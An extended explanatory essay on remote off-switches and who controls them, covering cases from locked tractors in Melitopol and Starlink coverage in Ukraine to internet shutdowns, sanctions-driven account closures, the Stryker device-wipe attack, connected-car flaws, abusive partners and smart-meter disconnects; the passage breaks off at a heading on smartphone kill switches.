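In spring 2022 Russian forces took tractors and combine harvesters from Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine, and shipped them 700 miles to Chechnya. CNN reported that they took 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership. When they tried to use the harvesters, they found that somebody had locked the machines remotely. The New World's *Everyday Philosophy* credits "resourceful Ukrainians" with the lock and says the Russians were no doubt working on a way around it.

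This use is hard to object to, because the machines were stolen and a disabled harvester parked in a yard in Chechnya hurts nobody. The science fiction writer and technology critic Cory Doctorow objected to what the episode revealed about everyone else's tractors. As The New World summarizes his argument, if Deere can lock a machine in Chechnya, it can lock one anywhere, and a hacker who gets into its systems could probably do so too. Doctorow traces the technology to locks that carmakers tied to a vehicle's identification number. The carmakers said these locks kept bad mechanics from fitting cheap parts, but he thinks they were meant to keep other companies from doing repairs. The serial-number check on the Polish trains worked in much the same way.

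In Melitopol, the lock stopped thieves. The case provides no example of Deere locking out a paying farmer, so this half of Doctorow's argument is about what Deere could do. His point still holds, because a harvester's lock cannot distinguish a thief from an owner, just as a car's starter interrupt device cannot detect who has paid. One answer is to let only the owner control the switch. But soldiers in an occupied city can force an owner to unlock a machine, so there it helps if someone beyond their reach controls the switch.

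Ukraine's army relies heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the order, that in late September 2022 Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including parts of Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. At least a hundred terminals lost service. Troops lost communications, drones lost their link, and an attempt to encircle Russian forces at the town of Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate, so the order remains an allegation. In a separate, better-known episode in September 2022, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on coverage near Crimea for a naval drone attack.

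The argument for both decisions is that a company may not want its network used for an attack it thinks could start a nuclear war, and Musk reportedly feared nuclear retaliation by Russia. A customer refused a new service can at least plan without it. If the Kherson account is right, soldiers who had planned to use the service lost it during an offensive, when they had no safe state to fall back on, and Ukraine had no way to appeal a military decision made by one man.

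Microsoft moved more slowly. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Microsoft's terms already prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company hired an outside law firm, which reviewed Microsoft's business records without opening the customer's files. On September 25 Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity.

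Microsoft acted under a published rule, after an investigation, and cut off only the services in question. It also explained its decision publicly, which would have been harder if it had cut them off under government pressure. Critics can still object that an American company shouldn't decide which intelligence tools another state may use, though Microsoft's power to decide this was limited in practice. The Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August story. An AI supplier cutting off a customer would face the same limit wherever a rival offered a similar model.

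### How hidden control comes to light

Kindle and Revolv owners knew immediately what had happened and who had done it, and both groups were offered compensation within a few months. The Polish train operators first had to discover that locks, rather than faults, had stopped their trains. They found out because a workshop was losing money so fast that it hired people with rare skills, and because so many trains had stopped in similar circumstances that an ordinary fault was hard to believe.

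A lock in a chip would be even harder to find. *Kill switches*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's magazine Cursor, cites engineers at the university who say that chips contain billions of components and that no test protocol can detect subtle hidden behaviour. Jan Friso Groote, a professor there, gives the example of a solar panel with a component that waits for a particular code or counts down to a date. Buyers can't simply insist on a product without a remote channel, either. Savio Sciancalepore, who researches the security of connected devices, notes that a manufacturer can use the same channel to repair a vulnerability or to disable the device.

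Buyers can still check for remote control before anything goes wrong. In 2025 the Norwegian public transport company Ruter examined a bus made by China's Yutong and found a SIM card connected to the battery monitoring system. According to Cursor, Yutong could disable its buses with a software update, although nobody has shown that it has done so. Ruter thought that removing the card would solve the problem because the bus had little integration with other systems. The Eindhoven engineers doubt that anyone could be completely certain of that.

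Independent inspection also depends on inspectors who aren't afraid of the manufacturer. Newag reported the Polish researchers' work to the security services, and according to rysiek it asked Poland's Internal Security Agency to put everyone who attended their first conference talk under "special surveillance". Krzysztof Izdebski, a lawyer for the Stefan Batory Foundation, said that, judging by media accounts, Newag's lawsuit might be a SLAPP, a suit meant to discourage public debate. Even if Newag loses, the next team that a workshop calls may well turn down the job because of the cost of defending such a case.

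Unit 8200 could take its data elsewhere, but a railway can't replace its trains in a few days, and Ukraine's army had no comparable network to switch to. Buyers who can't easily switch have most of their bargaining power before they sign. For equipment bought with public money, rysiek proposes that the contract include at least the source code, full documentation and a licence that lets outside contractors modify the software.

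## How have governments used remote disabling?

Governments seldom need to build their own off-switches, because phone companies, software suppliers and manufacturers already have them. A regulator can order these companies to use them, or threaten their licences if they refuse. The strength of the evidence varies widely between reported cases. Some are demonstrated uses, in which a government verifiably used a switch. Others are demonstrated capabilities, in which a test or document shows only that somebody could use one, and the rest are allegations.

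### Internet shutdowns

Documented government use of remote disabling is most common in communications. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the annual count by the advocacy group Access Now, recorded at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 and India had 65.

Access Now defines a shutdown as a deliberate disruption that makes the internet, or a platform people use to message each other, effectively unusable for a particular population or place. It must last more than an hour, and researchers must be able to attribute it to somebody. The group counts decisions rather than outages. Iraq's six shutdowns for school exams in 2025, for example, consisted of 36 nationwide interruptions and 16 more in the Kurdistan region. A platform block that lasts several years counts once in each year.

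The total is therefore a poor measure of how long people spent offline, and its recent rise is small. Access Now first reported 296 shutdowns for 2024 and later added eight, a revision almost as large as the whole increase in 2025. India's figure is high partly because its authorities must publish their orders, while Myanmar's army has probably imposed hundreds of local shutdowns that nobody recorded. The total also includes air strikes on power stations and the confiscation of satellite terminals, which cut people off without anyone using an off-switch.

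The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes open internet access, keeps a separate tracker. Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* reports 916 events over seven years, or about 131 a year. Of these, 71% lasted a day or less. Blocks on particular services last much longer, and those still in force have a median duration of more than 900 days.

The reasons governments give for internet shutdowns often don't match the timing. In 2025, 64 shutdowns coincided with protests or political instability. Outside India, authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of these, according to Rosson and Anthonio of Access Now. The authorities who did so cited national security or public safety, although most of the shutdowns came during protests against the government or by opposition parties. Access Now opposes all shutdowns, so its judgment of motives isn't neutral, but readers can check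 the dates independently.

Governments in Iraq, Syria and elsewhere shut down the internet during exams. They say they want to stop cheating, and that is probably their real reason, since the shutdowns match the exam timetable. But a whole country loses its internet because some teenagers might cheat, and, as Mitchell points out, they can still do so with an ordinary phone call and an earpiece.

Thailand had a good reason too when it twice cut electricity, phone lines and internet service to places just across the border in Myanmar, where criminals run online scams from guarded compounds. The compounds switched to generators and Starlink, then sold electricity at a large markup to neighbours who had lost theirs.

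Iran imposed two national shutdowns in 2026. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, recorded Iranian traffic falling to near zero on January 8, during nationwide protests, and recovering more fully from January 27. A US-based rights group later confirmed more than 7,000 killings in the unrest. The second shutdown began on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. NIAC (2026), an Iranian American advocacy group, accepts that a state under attack may need to protect its military communications. However, Iran did not begin restoring access until May 26, though a ceasefire had begun on April 8. Traffic then reached only 40% of its earlier peak.

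Iran's main internet addresses stayed visible to the rest of the world throughout both shutdowns, so Cloudflare infers that the authorities filtered traffic instead of disconnecting the country's networks. A filter can let approved users through, so officials who order a shutdown can stay online.

### Uganda's election

On January 5, 2026, ten days before Uganda's general election, Aminah Zawedde, the top civil servant at the country's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance, told journalists that reports of a coming internet shutdown were false and misleading. She said the government had made no such decision (Ministry of ICT and National Guidance, 2026).

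By then Starlink had disabled its terminals in Uganda at the request of the telecoms regulator, the Uganda Communications Commission. Citizen Digital's *Starlink blocks Ugandan users after government's request* (2026) quotes a letter in which the company explained that it had no licence in Uganda and that people had brought the terminals in illegally. The request therefore had a legal basis, but disabling the terminals also closed one way around an internet shutdown.

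On January 13 the regulator ordered every mobile operator and internet provider to cut off public access from 6 p.m. The order also suspended sales of new SIM cards and some data roaming, according to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' *Press Release on the Suspension of Public Internet Access, Selected Mobile Services* (2026). Companies that disobeyed risked a fine or the suspension of their licence. The government could not cut access directly, so it sent the order in a letter to the companies' chief executives, and traffic collapsed at 6 p.m.

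The letter gave misinformation and electoral fraud as the reasons. But the shutdown covered both the vote and the count, so it would also block accurate reports of fraud. Four days before it began, the government had suspended the permits of several human rights and monitoring groups. OONI's *Uganda blocked social media following 2026 general election* (2026) notes that the government had also cut off the internet during the previous election, from January 13 to 18, 2021. These earlier actions make it hard to believe that the 2026 shutdown was a response to a sudden emergency.

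The regulator tried to limit the damage by exempting certain systems, including those used for health care, banking and government, but this didn't work well. A local contact told the Internet Society (2026) that "a lot of local stuff has broken that shouldn't" and was trying to get government services back online. Presumably some exempt systems relied on others that weren't exempt. Uganda's two largest mobile operators reportedly lost more than $6 million in data revenue.

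Access returned on January 18, after four days and five hours. The regulator kept WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and X blocked, but said this was now to prevent "misuse that could threaten public order". Instagram and X were working again within about a week, but the Internet Society still listed the Facebook and WhatsApp blocks as ongoing after 165 days. Temporary shutdowns can easily turn into permanent restrictions. Worldwide, 75 shutdowns in 33 countries continued from 2025 into 2026.

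### San Francisco's stations and a secret protocol

BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's public rail agency, used the same method on a much smaller scale. In July 2011 a BART police officer shot a man dead, and protesters disrupted the trains. When BART learned of another protest planned for August 11, it cut mobile phone service in selected stations for three hours. This is a demonstrated use, which BART openly admitted. BART controlled the underground network equipment, so it didn't need the phone companies to agree.

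BART (2011) argued that the organisers planned to coordinate by phone and share the positions of its police, and that overcrowded platforms would endanger everyone on them. The danger was real, since a crowd can push people onto the tracks. But BART cut off phone service before any disruption had begun, including for passengers who might have needed to call an ambulance, though it pointed out that many of its police officers were in the stations.

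The shutdown also gave people a new reason to protest, and four days later demonstrations against it led BART to close several stations. Nepal's government made a similar mistake in September 2025, when it banned 26 social media platforms that had not registered with it. More than 75 people died in the mass protests that followed. The government lifted the ban after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards.

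In December 2011 BART adopted a policy that allows it to cut cell service only in "extraordinary circumstances", such as when someone might use a phone to detonate a bomb. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, said the August shutdown would never have happened under this policy.

Bombs also led to a US federal protocol for shutting down mobile service, Standard Operating Procedure 303. After the London bombings of July 2005, US authorities cut service in several New York road tunnels without warning the phone companies. The protocol was drawn up the following year to make such decisions more orderly. According to a government report quoted by Vice, it covers shutdowns in a single tunnel or an entire metropolitan area. State homeland security advisers, their deputies or a federal operations centre decide whether to cut service, and a separate federal centre arranges the shutdown with the companies.

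That division between deciding on a shutdown and carrying it out is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't involve a judge. The public has also had little chance to assess the rest of the protocol. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the group that had complained about car locks, requested the text in July 2012 and won in a district court. The government appealed, arguing among other things that publication could help criminals impersonate the officials who verify a shutdown order. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit held in *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* that much, if not all, of the protocol was exempt from disclosure because releasing it could endanger lives. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016, and the government released parts of the text later that year.

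The worry about impersonation is a good reason to hide passwords and contact details, but a weak reason to hide the shutdown criteria. The protocol counts only as a demonstrated capability because no public record confirms that anyone has used it.

California addressed the same problem with a law that Governor Jerry Brown signed in 2013, after vetoing an earlier version in 2012. A public body must normally obtain a court order before it interrupts communications to protect public safety or prevent crime. The judge must find probable cause that people are using or will use the service unlawfully, and that serious and immediate danger will follow without action. The interruption must also be narrow enough to avoid infringing free speech and other rights.

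In an extreme emergency, officials may act before getting a court order if there is a danger of death or serious injury and no time to reach a judge. They must then apply for an order, normally within six hours. A cut as short as BART's could end before a judge saw the application, but officials who know they must justify it in court the same day have a reason to hesitate.

### Sanctions that switch off an account

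Sanctions reach further than Uganda's regulator, which had power only over companies that operate in Uganda. In February 2025 President Donald Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Such sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to the person named. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

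Microsoft disputes part of this. Its president, Brad Smith, said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. The company acknowledged being in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection, which leaves open who turned off the account. Khan's loss of his email is well established, but the claim that Microsoft cut him off on its own initiative remains an allegation.

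Either way, the ICC had learned how much it depended on a company subject to American law. In October 2025 it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German alternative. The US had sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, that August. He told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his hotel booking in France.

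The Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49% of Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery in western India. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, and employees lost access to their email and to Teams, Microsoft's meeting and messaging software. Nayara said that it had paid for its licences in full and that Microsoft had acted without notice. It also pointed out that EU sanctions do not bind an Indian company, and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension.

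Nayara went to the Delhi High Court on July 28, and Microsoft restored the services two days later. Microsoft said it was discussing with the EU how to keep them running, but it didn't explain in detail why it had cut them off. The case shows that Microsoft used remote disabling, but no evidence has emerged that a European official asked it to. Because it does business in Europe, Microsoft may have decided it was safer to cut off the services first and check the law later.

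Microsoft, like any supplier, has to be able to close accounts when customers stop paying or a thief steals a password. Any government with legal power over a supplier can use the same controls to enforce foreign policy, even though they weren't designed for that, and a multinational company is subject to several governments at once. The June 2026 order against Anthropic also relied on this kind of legal power.

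A supplier's promises offer limited protection. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. This promise probably wouldn't help someone in Khan's position, because the sanctions named him personally and nobody had to order Microsoft to suspend anything. Nayara's best protection was a court in its own country that could hear a case against Microsoft within days.

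### Buses, inverters and fighter jets

Governments are nervous about imported equipment for the same reason. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the state's intelligence work, so the Chinese government might also be able to use a switch that a Chinese manufacturer controls.

In 2025, Oslo's transport company Ruter tested a new electric bus from Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL in an isolated space inside a mountain. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the cameras on the buses had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures. Only the Yutong bus could receive software updates over a network, and its SIM card gave the manufacturer access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus.

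Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". It said that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. This is hard to reconcile with the access to the power system that Ruter found. But Ruter doesn't report stopping a bus remotely. It showed that a channel exists and inferred that the channel could be used to stop a bus, so its finding is evidence of a capability but not of any intention to use it.

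The test also led Ruter to take precautions. Besides cutting the bus off from the network, it can delay incoming updates and inspect them first. It is also building firewalls and tightening its requirements for future purchases. Ruter thinks this has to happen soon, because the next generation of buses will have more closely connected systems that are harder to separate.

The evidence about Chinese solar inverters is weaker. In May 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people, that American experts who take apart imported equipment had found undocumented communication devices, including mobile radios, in some inverters and batteries. Such a radio could bypass the firewall that a power company relies on, and switching off many inverters at once could destabilise a grid. But the sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. The US energy department noted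 that undocumented functions need not be malicious. China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called a smear. The existence of the radios therefore rests on anonymous accounts, and any plan to use them as an off-switch is speculation. (The Deye inverters that stopped working in November 2024 were a separate matter.)

America's allies have similar fears about American weapons. In March 2025 the US briefly stopped giving Ukraine military aid and intelligence. European politicians and commentators then asked whether Washington could remotely disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to their countries. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that "there is no kill switch", and Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. Nobody has produced evidence of such a switch.

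The US hardly needs a stop command for the F-35, because foreign operators depend on the US for spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the jet recognise enemy radars. If these stopped arriving, the aircraft would still fly, but it would become less useful month by month. In practice, this dependence resembles a permission that expires unless the US renews it, and denying that a stop command exists doesn't address it.

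Suspicion that suppliers could remotely disable equipment has already affected purchases. In November 2024 Lithuania passed a law to block Chinese remote access to larger solar, wind and battery installations, although nobody had shown that China had used such access to turn one off. In March 2025 Canada ordered a review of its plan to buy 88 F-35s, and Portugal's defence minister questioned whether his country should buy the jet, citing the unpredictability of US policy. Rumours of an off-switch were only one influence on the F-35 debate, alongside cost and a wider quarrel with Washington. China's suspicions about Nvidia's chips have also complicated the sale of American AI hardware.

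An exporter can't easily disprove such a rumour. Ruter needed physical access to a bus and a test site inside a mountain to reach its findings, and few buyers could test a fighter jet the same way.

### Is the US drunk-driving rule a "kill switch"?

Section 24220 of the 2021 US infrastructure law directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to require new passenger cars to have technology that prevents drunk or impaired driving. Critics, including the Republican congressman Thomas Massie, call this a "kill switch" mandate.

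The label is partly accurate. The law describes a system that passively monitors how someone drives, measures the driver's blood alcohol, or does both. If the system detects impairment or a blood alcohol level over the limit, it must be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation", which makes it an off-switch. But the car's own computer would trigger the switch, and the section doesn't require a network connection or give police, manufacturers or anyone else the ability to stop a car remotely.

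Drunk driving kills more than 12,000 people a year in the United States, and the law cites an estimate that the technology could prevent more than 9,400 deaths annually. The stronger objection is that the technology could wrongly block sober drivers. Americans make several hundred million car trips a day, so an error on one sober trip in 10,000 would strand tens of thousands of people daily. The section doesn't require an emergency override like the one in a lender's starter interrupt device.

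No car has to have the system yet. The regulator asked for public comments in January 2024, then missed the law's November 2024 deadline for a final rule. The regulator had still not proposed a standard in January 2026, when the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against Massie's attempt to block funding for the mandate.

Remote control could still be added later, because the section doesn't forbid connecting the system to a network. Many new cars already have a modem for software updates. If a carmaker connected the system to that modem, perhaps only to correct false alarms, the carmaker would become a switch holder, and a court or government could order it to stop a particular driver's car.

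## How have attackers, insiders and abusive partners taken over off-switches?

An intruder who gets hold of the right login can use a company's off-switch without the law, contract or threat that a government usually needs to make the company use it.

### The attack on Stryker

Stryker, a Michigan company with about 56,000 employees, makes surgical tools, hospital beds and joint implants. It managed its laptops and phones with Intune, Microsoft's device management system. Intune's erase command is meant for cases such as a laptop left on a train.

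On March 11, 2026, intruders sent that command to devices across much of Stryker. *Attack on Stryker's Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026) gives the most detailed account, relaying what a source familiar with the incident told the news site BleepingComputer. According to the source, the intruders took over an administrator's account, used it to create another with the highest level of access, and then erased devices between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC. On the day of the attack, an anonymous source also told Krebs on Security (2026) that the attackers appeared to have used Intune.

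Early reports said the attackers had used no malware, and Stryker said it had found no sign of any. Stryker corrected this on March 23. According to its *Customer Updates* (2026), investigators had found a malicious file that the intruders used to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread to other machines, and published accounts still attribute the erasing to Intune's own command.

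Three figures for the number of erased devices are in circulation:

- **200,000.** This comes from the attackers, a group called Handala, and even their claim exists in two versions. As Krebs on Security reports it, the group said on Telegram that it had erased data from more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack* describes a message on Stryker's own systems, in which the group claimed to have hit that many and wiped many of them. Eight days after the attack, The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence* repeated the number as fact, without attributing it to anyone.
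- **Nearly 80,000.** This comes from BleepingComputer's single anonymous source.
- **40,000.** Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, gave this figure for laptops alone, according to Stryker's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He also mentioned phones but didn't say how many.

Lobo's figure is the only one from a named source. It is consistent with the estimate of 80,000 if phones and other computers made up the rest. The attackers' figure works out to more than three devices per employee, and they had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

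Handala presents itself as an activist group and said it was retaliating for a missile strike on an Iranian school. The US Justice Department says Iran's intelligence ministry ran the website where the group claimed the attack.

Stryker sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland that day, according to Irish news reports. Lobo later said the company "couldn't make product for almost 3 weeks", but Stryker's *2026 First Quarter Form 10-Q* (2026) says manufacturing resumed "shortly after" the attack. The plants probably came back one at a time, since the company was describing critical lines as returning on March 23 and said all its factories were fully operational in the week of April 1.

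Stryker's first-quarter sales grew by 2.6%, compared with at least 10% in every quarter of 2025, Healthcare Dive reports. A large acquisition had lifted the 2025 figures, so a better measure of the damage may be one analyst's estimate that sales fell about $317 million short of market expectations. Stryker kept its full-year forecast because it expected to make most of the delayed sales later.

Stryker said that hospitals had rescheduled some operations because personalised implants shipped late. In Britain, the National Health Service set up an interim ordering system, according to Cybersecurity Dive. US prosecutors said the attack had also interfered with emergency care in Maryland, where clinicians had to rely on radio and verbal descriptions. Stryker insists that the attack did not touch its medical products. The prosecutors and Stryker can both be right, because some hospitals had cut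 their connections to Stryker as a precaution. This was a reasonable use of an off-switch, but it meant that some hospitals stopped accepting patient data from ambulances even though Stryker's system for sending it was working normally.

The attack also reached devices that Stryker didn't own. Employees who wanted work email on their own phones had enrolled them in Intune. In unconfirmed Reddit posts that Zero Day collected, one person said they lost all the personal data on their enrolled devices. Another said they could no longer log in to many accounts because they had used the erased phone to get security codes.

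Stryker had no command to restore an erased laptop. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) responded within a week by urging other organisations to tighten the settings of their device management systems.

### A colleague's login in Texas

An insider can take over an off-switch without breaking in. In February 2010 Texas Auto Center, a car dealership in Austin, laid off an employee and closed his account on the website that controlled its customers' starter interrupt devices. Kevin Poulsen reported in Wired's *Hacker Disables More Than 100 Cars Remotely* (2010) that, according to the police, the man logged in again through a former colleague's account.

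He first looked up particular customers by name. Then he found the list of all 1,100 or so customers with a device and began working through it alphabetically. Over about five days, more than 100 people found that their cars would not start or that their horns were honking in the middle of the night. Some missed work, and some had to disconnect the battery to stop the noise. The dealership's staff at first blamed mechanical faults. The trouble ended when they reset every employee's password. The police traced the logins to the man's internet connection and arrested him.

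The dealership had closed his account, but he could still get in with somebody else's password. Apparently nobody noticed that he was using one employee's account to disable car after car, even though many of the customers were up to date with their payments.

The man did limited damage partly because he went through the list one customer at a time. The Stryker intruders, if the reported figures are right, erased hundreds of times as many devices in three hours. Software for managing large numbers of machines has to let an administrator act on many of them at once, so someone who steals an administrator's login can do the same.

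### Satellite modems and wind turbines

On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, thousands of satellite modems there began to go offline. The modems used KA-SAT, a satellite owned by the American company Viasat that provides internet access across Europe. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), intruders got into the part of the network that staff used to manage customers' modems. From there they sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, which overwrote data in the modems' memory and left them unable to connect.

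These commands were ordinary maintenance tools, and nobody had built them as an off-switch.

The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia that May. Britain's cybersecurity agency thought the main target was almost certainly the Ukrainian military, which used the network. The commands also disabled modems belonging to tens of thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe. Viasat said the modems had no permanent physical damage, but it shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to get people back online quickly.

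The German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating electricity because they could run automatically without the link. But Enercon could no longer monitor or reset them remotely, so a faulty turbine might need a visit from a technician.

The grid fared well because the turbines were designed to run without an expiring permission sent by satellite. If they had needed one, an attack aimed at Ukraine's army could have stopped up to 11 gigawatts of generation in countries that were not at war. The attackers could have done this by jamming the channel, without faking a command.

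### What researchers found in car alarms and manufacturers' websites

Many people now unlock, locate or start their cars with a phone app. The app sends the request to a company's server, which checks who sent it and passes the command to the car. If that check is faulty, a stranger may be able to control someone else's car. Because one server handles every customer, a single fault can expose all of them.

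Since 2019, security researchers have repeatedly found such faults. Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, examined two popular brands of connected car alarm, Viper and Pandora. Pandora had advertised its product as unhackable. The firm found that an outsider could have located and unlocked the cars and, in some cases, stopped the engine while somebody was driving.

In *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* (2023), Sam Curry and colleagues reported security flaws at more than a dozen carmakers and at Spireon, a vehicle-tracking company. Spireon's customers included lenders and police forces, and its administrator panel could disable a car's starter. Curry and other colleagues later found serious flaws at Kia and Subaru. In 2025 another researcher, Eaton Zveare, described a serious flaw in the dealer website of a carmaker he did not name.

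| System | Made public | Vehicles exposed | Time to repair after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viper and Pandora alarms | 2019 | Up to 3 million | Days |
| Spireon | 2023 | About 15.5 million | Before publication |
| Kia | 2024 | Millions, including most recent models | About two months |
| Subaru | 2025 | Millions in the US, Canada and Japan | One day |
| Unnamed carmaker's dealer website | 2025 | Not published; over 1,000 US dealers used it | About a week |

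The totals are estimates of how many vehicles an attacker could have reached in some way. An attacker could not have stopped all of them, because many cars accept remote commands to unlock or start but have no remote command to disable them. The researchers demonstrated these capabilities on their own cars or those of people who had agreed, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the same faults first.

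In April 2019 the technology site Motherboard reported that a hacker had broken into more than 27,000 accounts on two vehicle-tracking services, iTrack and ProTrack. The hacker said he could stop the engines of some vehicles if they were stationary or moving slowly, but had never done so. A manufacturer of the tracking hardware confirmed to Motherboard that the engine cut-off existed.

The companies made most of the repairs quickly, largely because they fixed the faults on their servers and nobody had to bring a car to a garage. But the repair times start from the day a researcher reported the fault, and some of these faults may have existed for years before that.

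Fixing a security flaw in a website also leaves authorised users with their access. Curry pointed out that after Subaru fixed the flaw, its employees could still look up where customers had driven over the previous year. They could misuse their access much as the former employee in Austin misused his colleague's.

### Partners with the right password

In many homes, one person sets up the smart lock, the thermostat and the car's app, and keeps the main account. This does no harm unless that person wants to frighten or control their partner.

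In June 2018 Nellie Bowles of the New York Times reported on more than 30 interviews with abuse victims, their lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. One woman's air conditioner kept switching off without her touching it. Another found that the code to her front door changed every day, and she couldn't work out why. The person doing such things may be miles away, and someone who complains that a thermostat changes by itself may not be believed.

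In *"A Stalker's Paradise"* (2018), Diana Freed and colleagues interviewed 39 survivors of partner abuse and 50 professionals who work with them. They found that abusers mostly use the ordinary features of a phone, app or account. Security engineers usually design against an outsider who has to get past the login. An abusive partner owns the account, knows the password or can force the victim to reveal it, so a login check that works as designed doesn't stop them.

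A company that could cut off an abuser's access may refuse because the abuser is its customer. In December 2023, Kashmir Hill of the New York Times described a woman in Louisiana whose husband was using the app for her Mercedes to track her after she left him. A judge had given her sole use of the car during the divorce, and she was making the payments. But the loan and title were in his name, so Mercedes told her that he was the customer and would have to remove the access himself. She eventually paid a mechanic $400 to disable the car's connection, which also disabled the navigation system and the emergency call button.

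Reuters reported on a San Francisco woman who had sued Tesla, alleging that it had failed to stop her husband from stalking her through its app. Tesla said he was a co-owner of the car and argued that it couldn't be expected to monitor every owner's app for misuse. The court ruled for Tesla.

The companies' customer service agents can't tell over the phone which of two people is the victim, and an abuser could pose as the victim to lock a partner out of the family car. But a court order resolves that doubt, and one already existed in the Louisiana case.

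US lawmakers dealt with phones first. The federal Safe Connections Act of 2022 lets survivors separate their line from an abuser's shared phone plan, generally within two business days of asking the phone company. California's SB 1394, signed in September 2024, applies the same idea to cars. A driver who can show a legal right to the car, for instance with a court order, can ask the manufacturer to end another person's remote access. The manufacturer must do so within two business days and may not require the account holder's consent. The law also calls for an in-car control for turning off remote access to the car's location. In 2025 California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 50, for other connected devices, which would cover the locks and thermostats in Bowles's interviews.

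These laws give a right to the person who depends on the device, whoever's name is on the account. Few of the borrowers, train operators and phone users in other disputes over off-switches have had a comparable right. But two business days is a long time for someone in danger, and an abuser who suddenly loses access will know that the victim has acted. Survivors may therefore want to choose carefully when to end the abuser's access, or to leave it in place until they have somewhere safe to go.

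### An off-switch in every electricity meter

By 2010, energy companies had begun to fit homes with smart meters that could disconnect the electricity remotely. In *Who controls the off switch?*, University of Cambridge security researchers Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria (2010) examined what would happen if a whole country installed these switches. They argued that the companies were giving attackers a national target for the sake of commercial convenience.

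The companies wanted the switch mainly to move customers in debt to prepayment, as suppliers in Great Britain can now do. They could also use it to offer cheaper tariffs to customers who accept interruptions, and to share out power cuts during a shortage. Italy's largest electricity company, Enel, had already installed some 30 million remotely controlled meters and saved a lot of money on visits.

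Anderson and Fuloria then considered how an attacker might use the switch. Cutting off a country's electricity is among the most damaging things an enemy can do, since almost everything else soon stops too, and they called such an attack "the cyber equivalent of a nuclear strike". Before meters had switches, an attacker would have had to hit power stations, transmission lines or substations, which companies were guarding increasingly well. With a switch in every meter, an attacker could leave all of these running and disconnect the customers instead. The attacker would need to control the system that sends the commands, the meters' software updates, or the cryptographic keys that make a command look genuine.

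Recovery could be the worst part of an attack on electricity meters. In December 2015 attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within hours because their staff only had to drive to a few dozen substations and close the circuit breakers by hand. If attackers disconnected ten million homes and also changed the keys in the meters, the electricity company could no longer reconnect anyone remotely. With 5,000 technicians each fixing 20 meters a day, reconnecting every home would take 100 days.

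No attack of this kind is publicly known, even though hundreds of millions of smart meters are now in use around the world. Not all of them have a disconnect switch, and an attacker who broke into one company's system would not necessarily reach a neighbouring company's. Attackers may also find it easier to keep attacking control rooms, as they did in Ukraine. But Anderson and Fuloria argued about how much damage one successful intrusion could do, and the lack of known attacks is little evidence about that. The Stryker intruders, for example, needed three hours and, as far as public accounts show, one administrator's login.

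An energy company could reduce the danger by fitting the switch only in homes that need prepayment. It would then have to send someone to each of those homes, the expense the remote switch was supposed to avoid.

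## What did the smartphone kill switch achieve, and at what cost?

On most smartphones, the owner controls the off-switch. After a theft, the owner can lock the phone from another device, which makes it hard for the thief to sell. This is the strongest case for remote locks, because the lock protects the person who uses the device and mostly hurts thieves.

### How the lock survives an erasure

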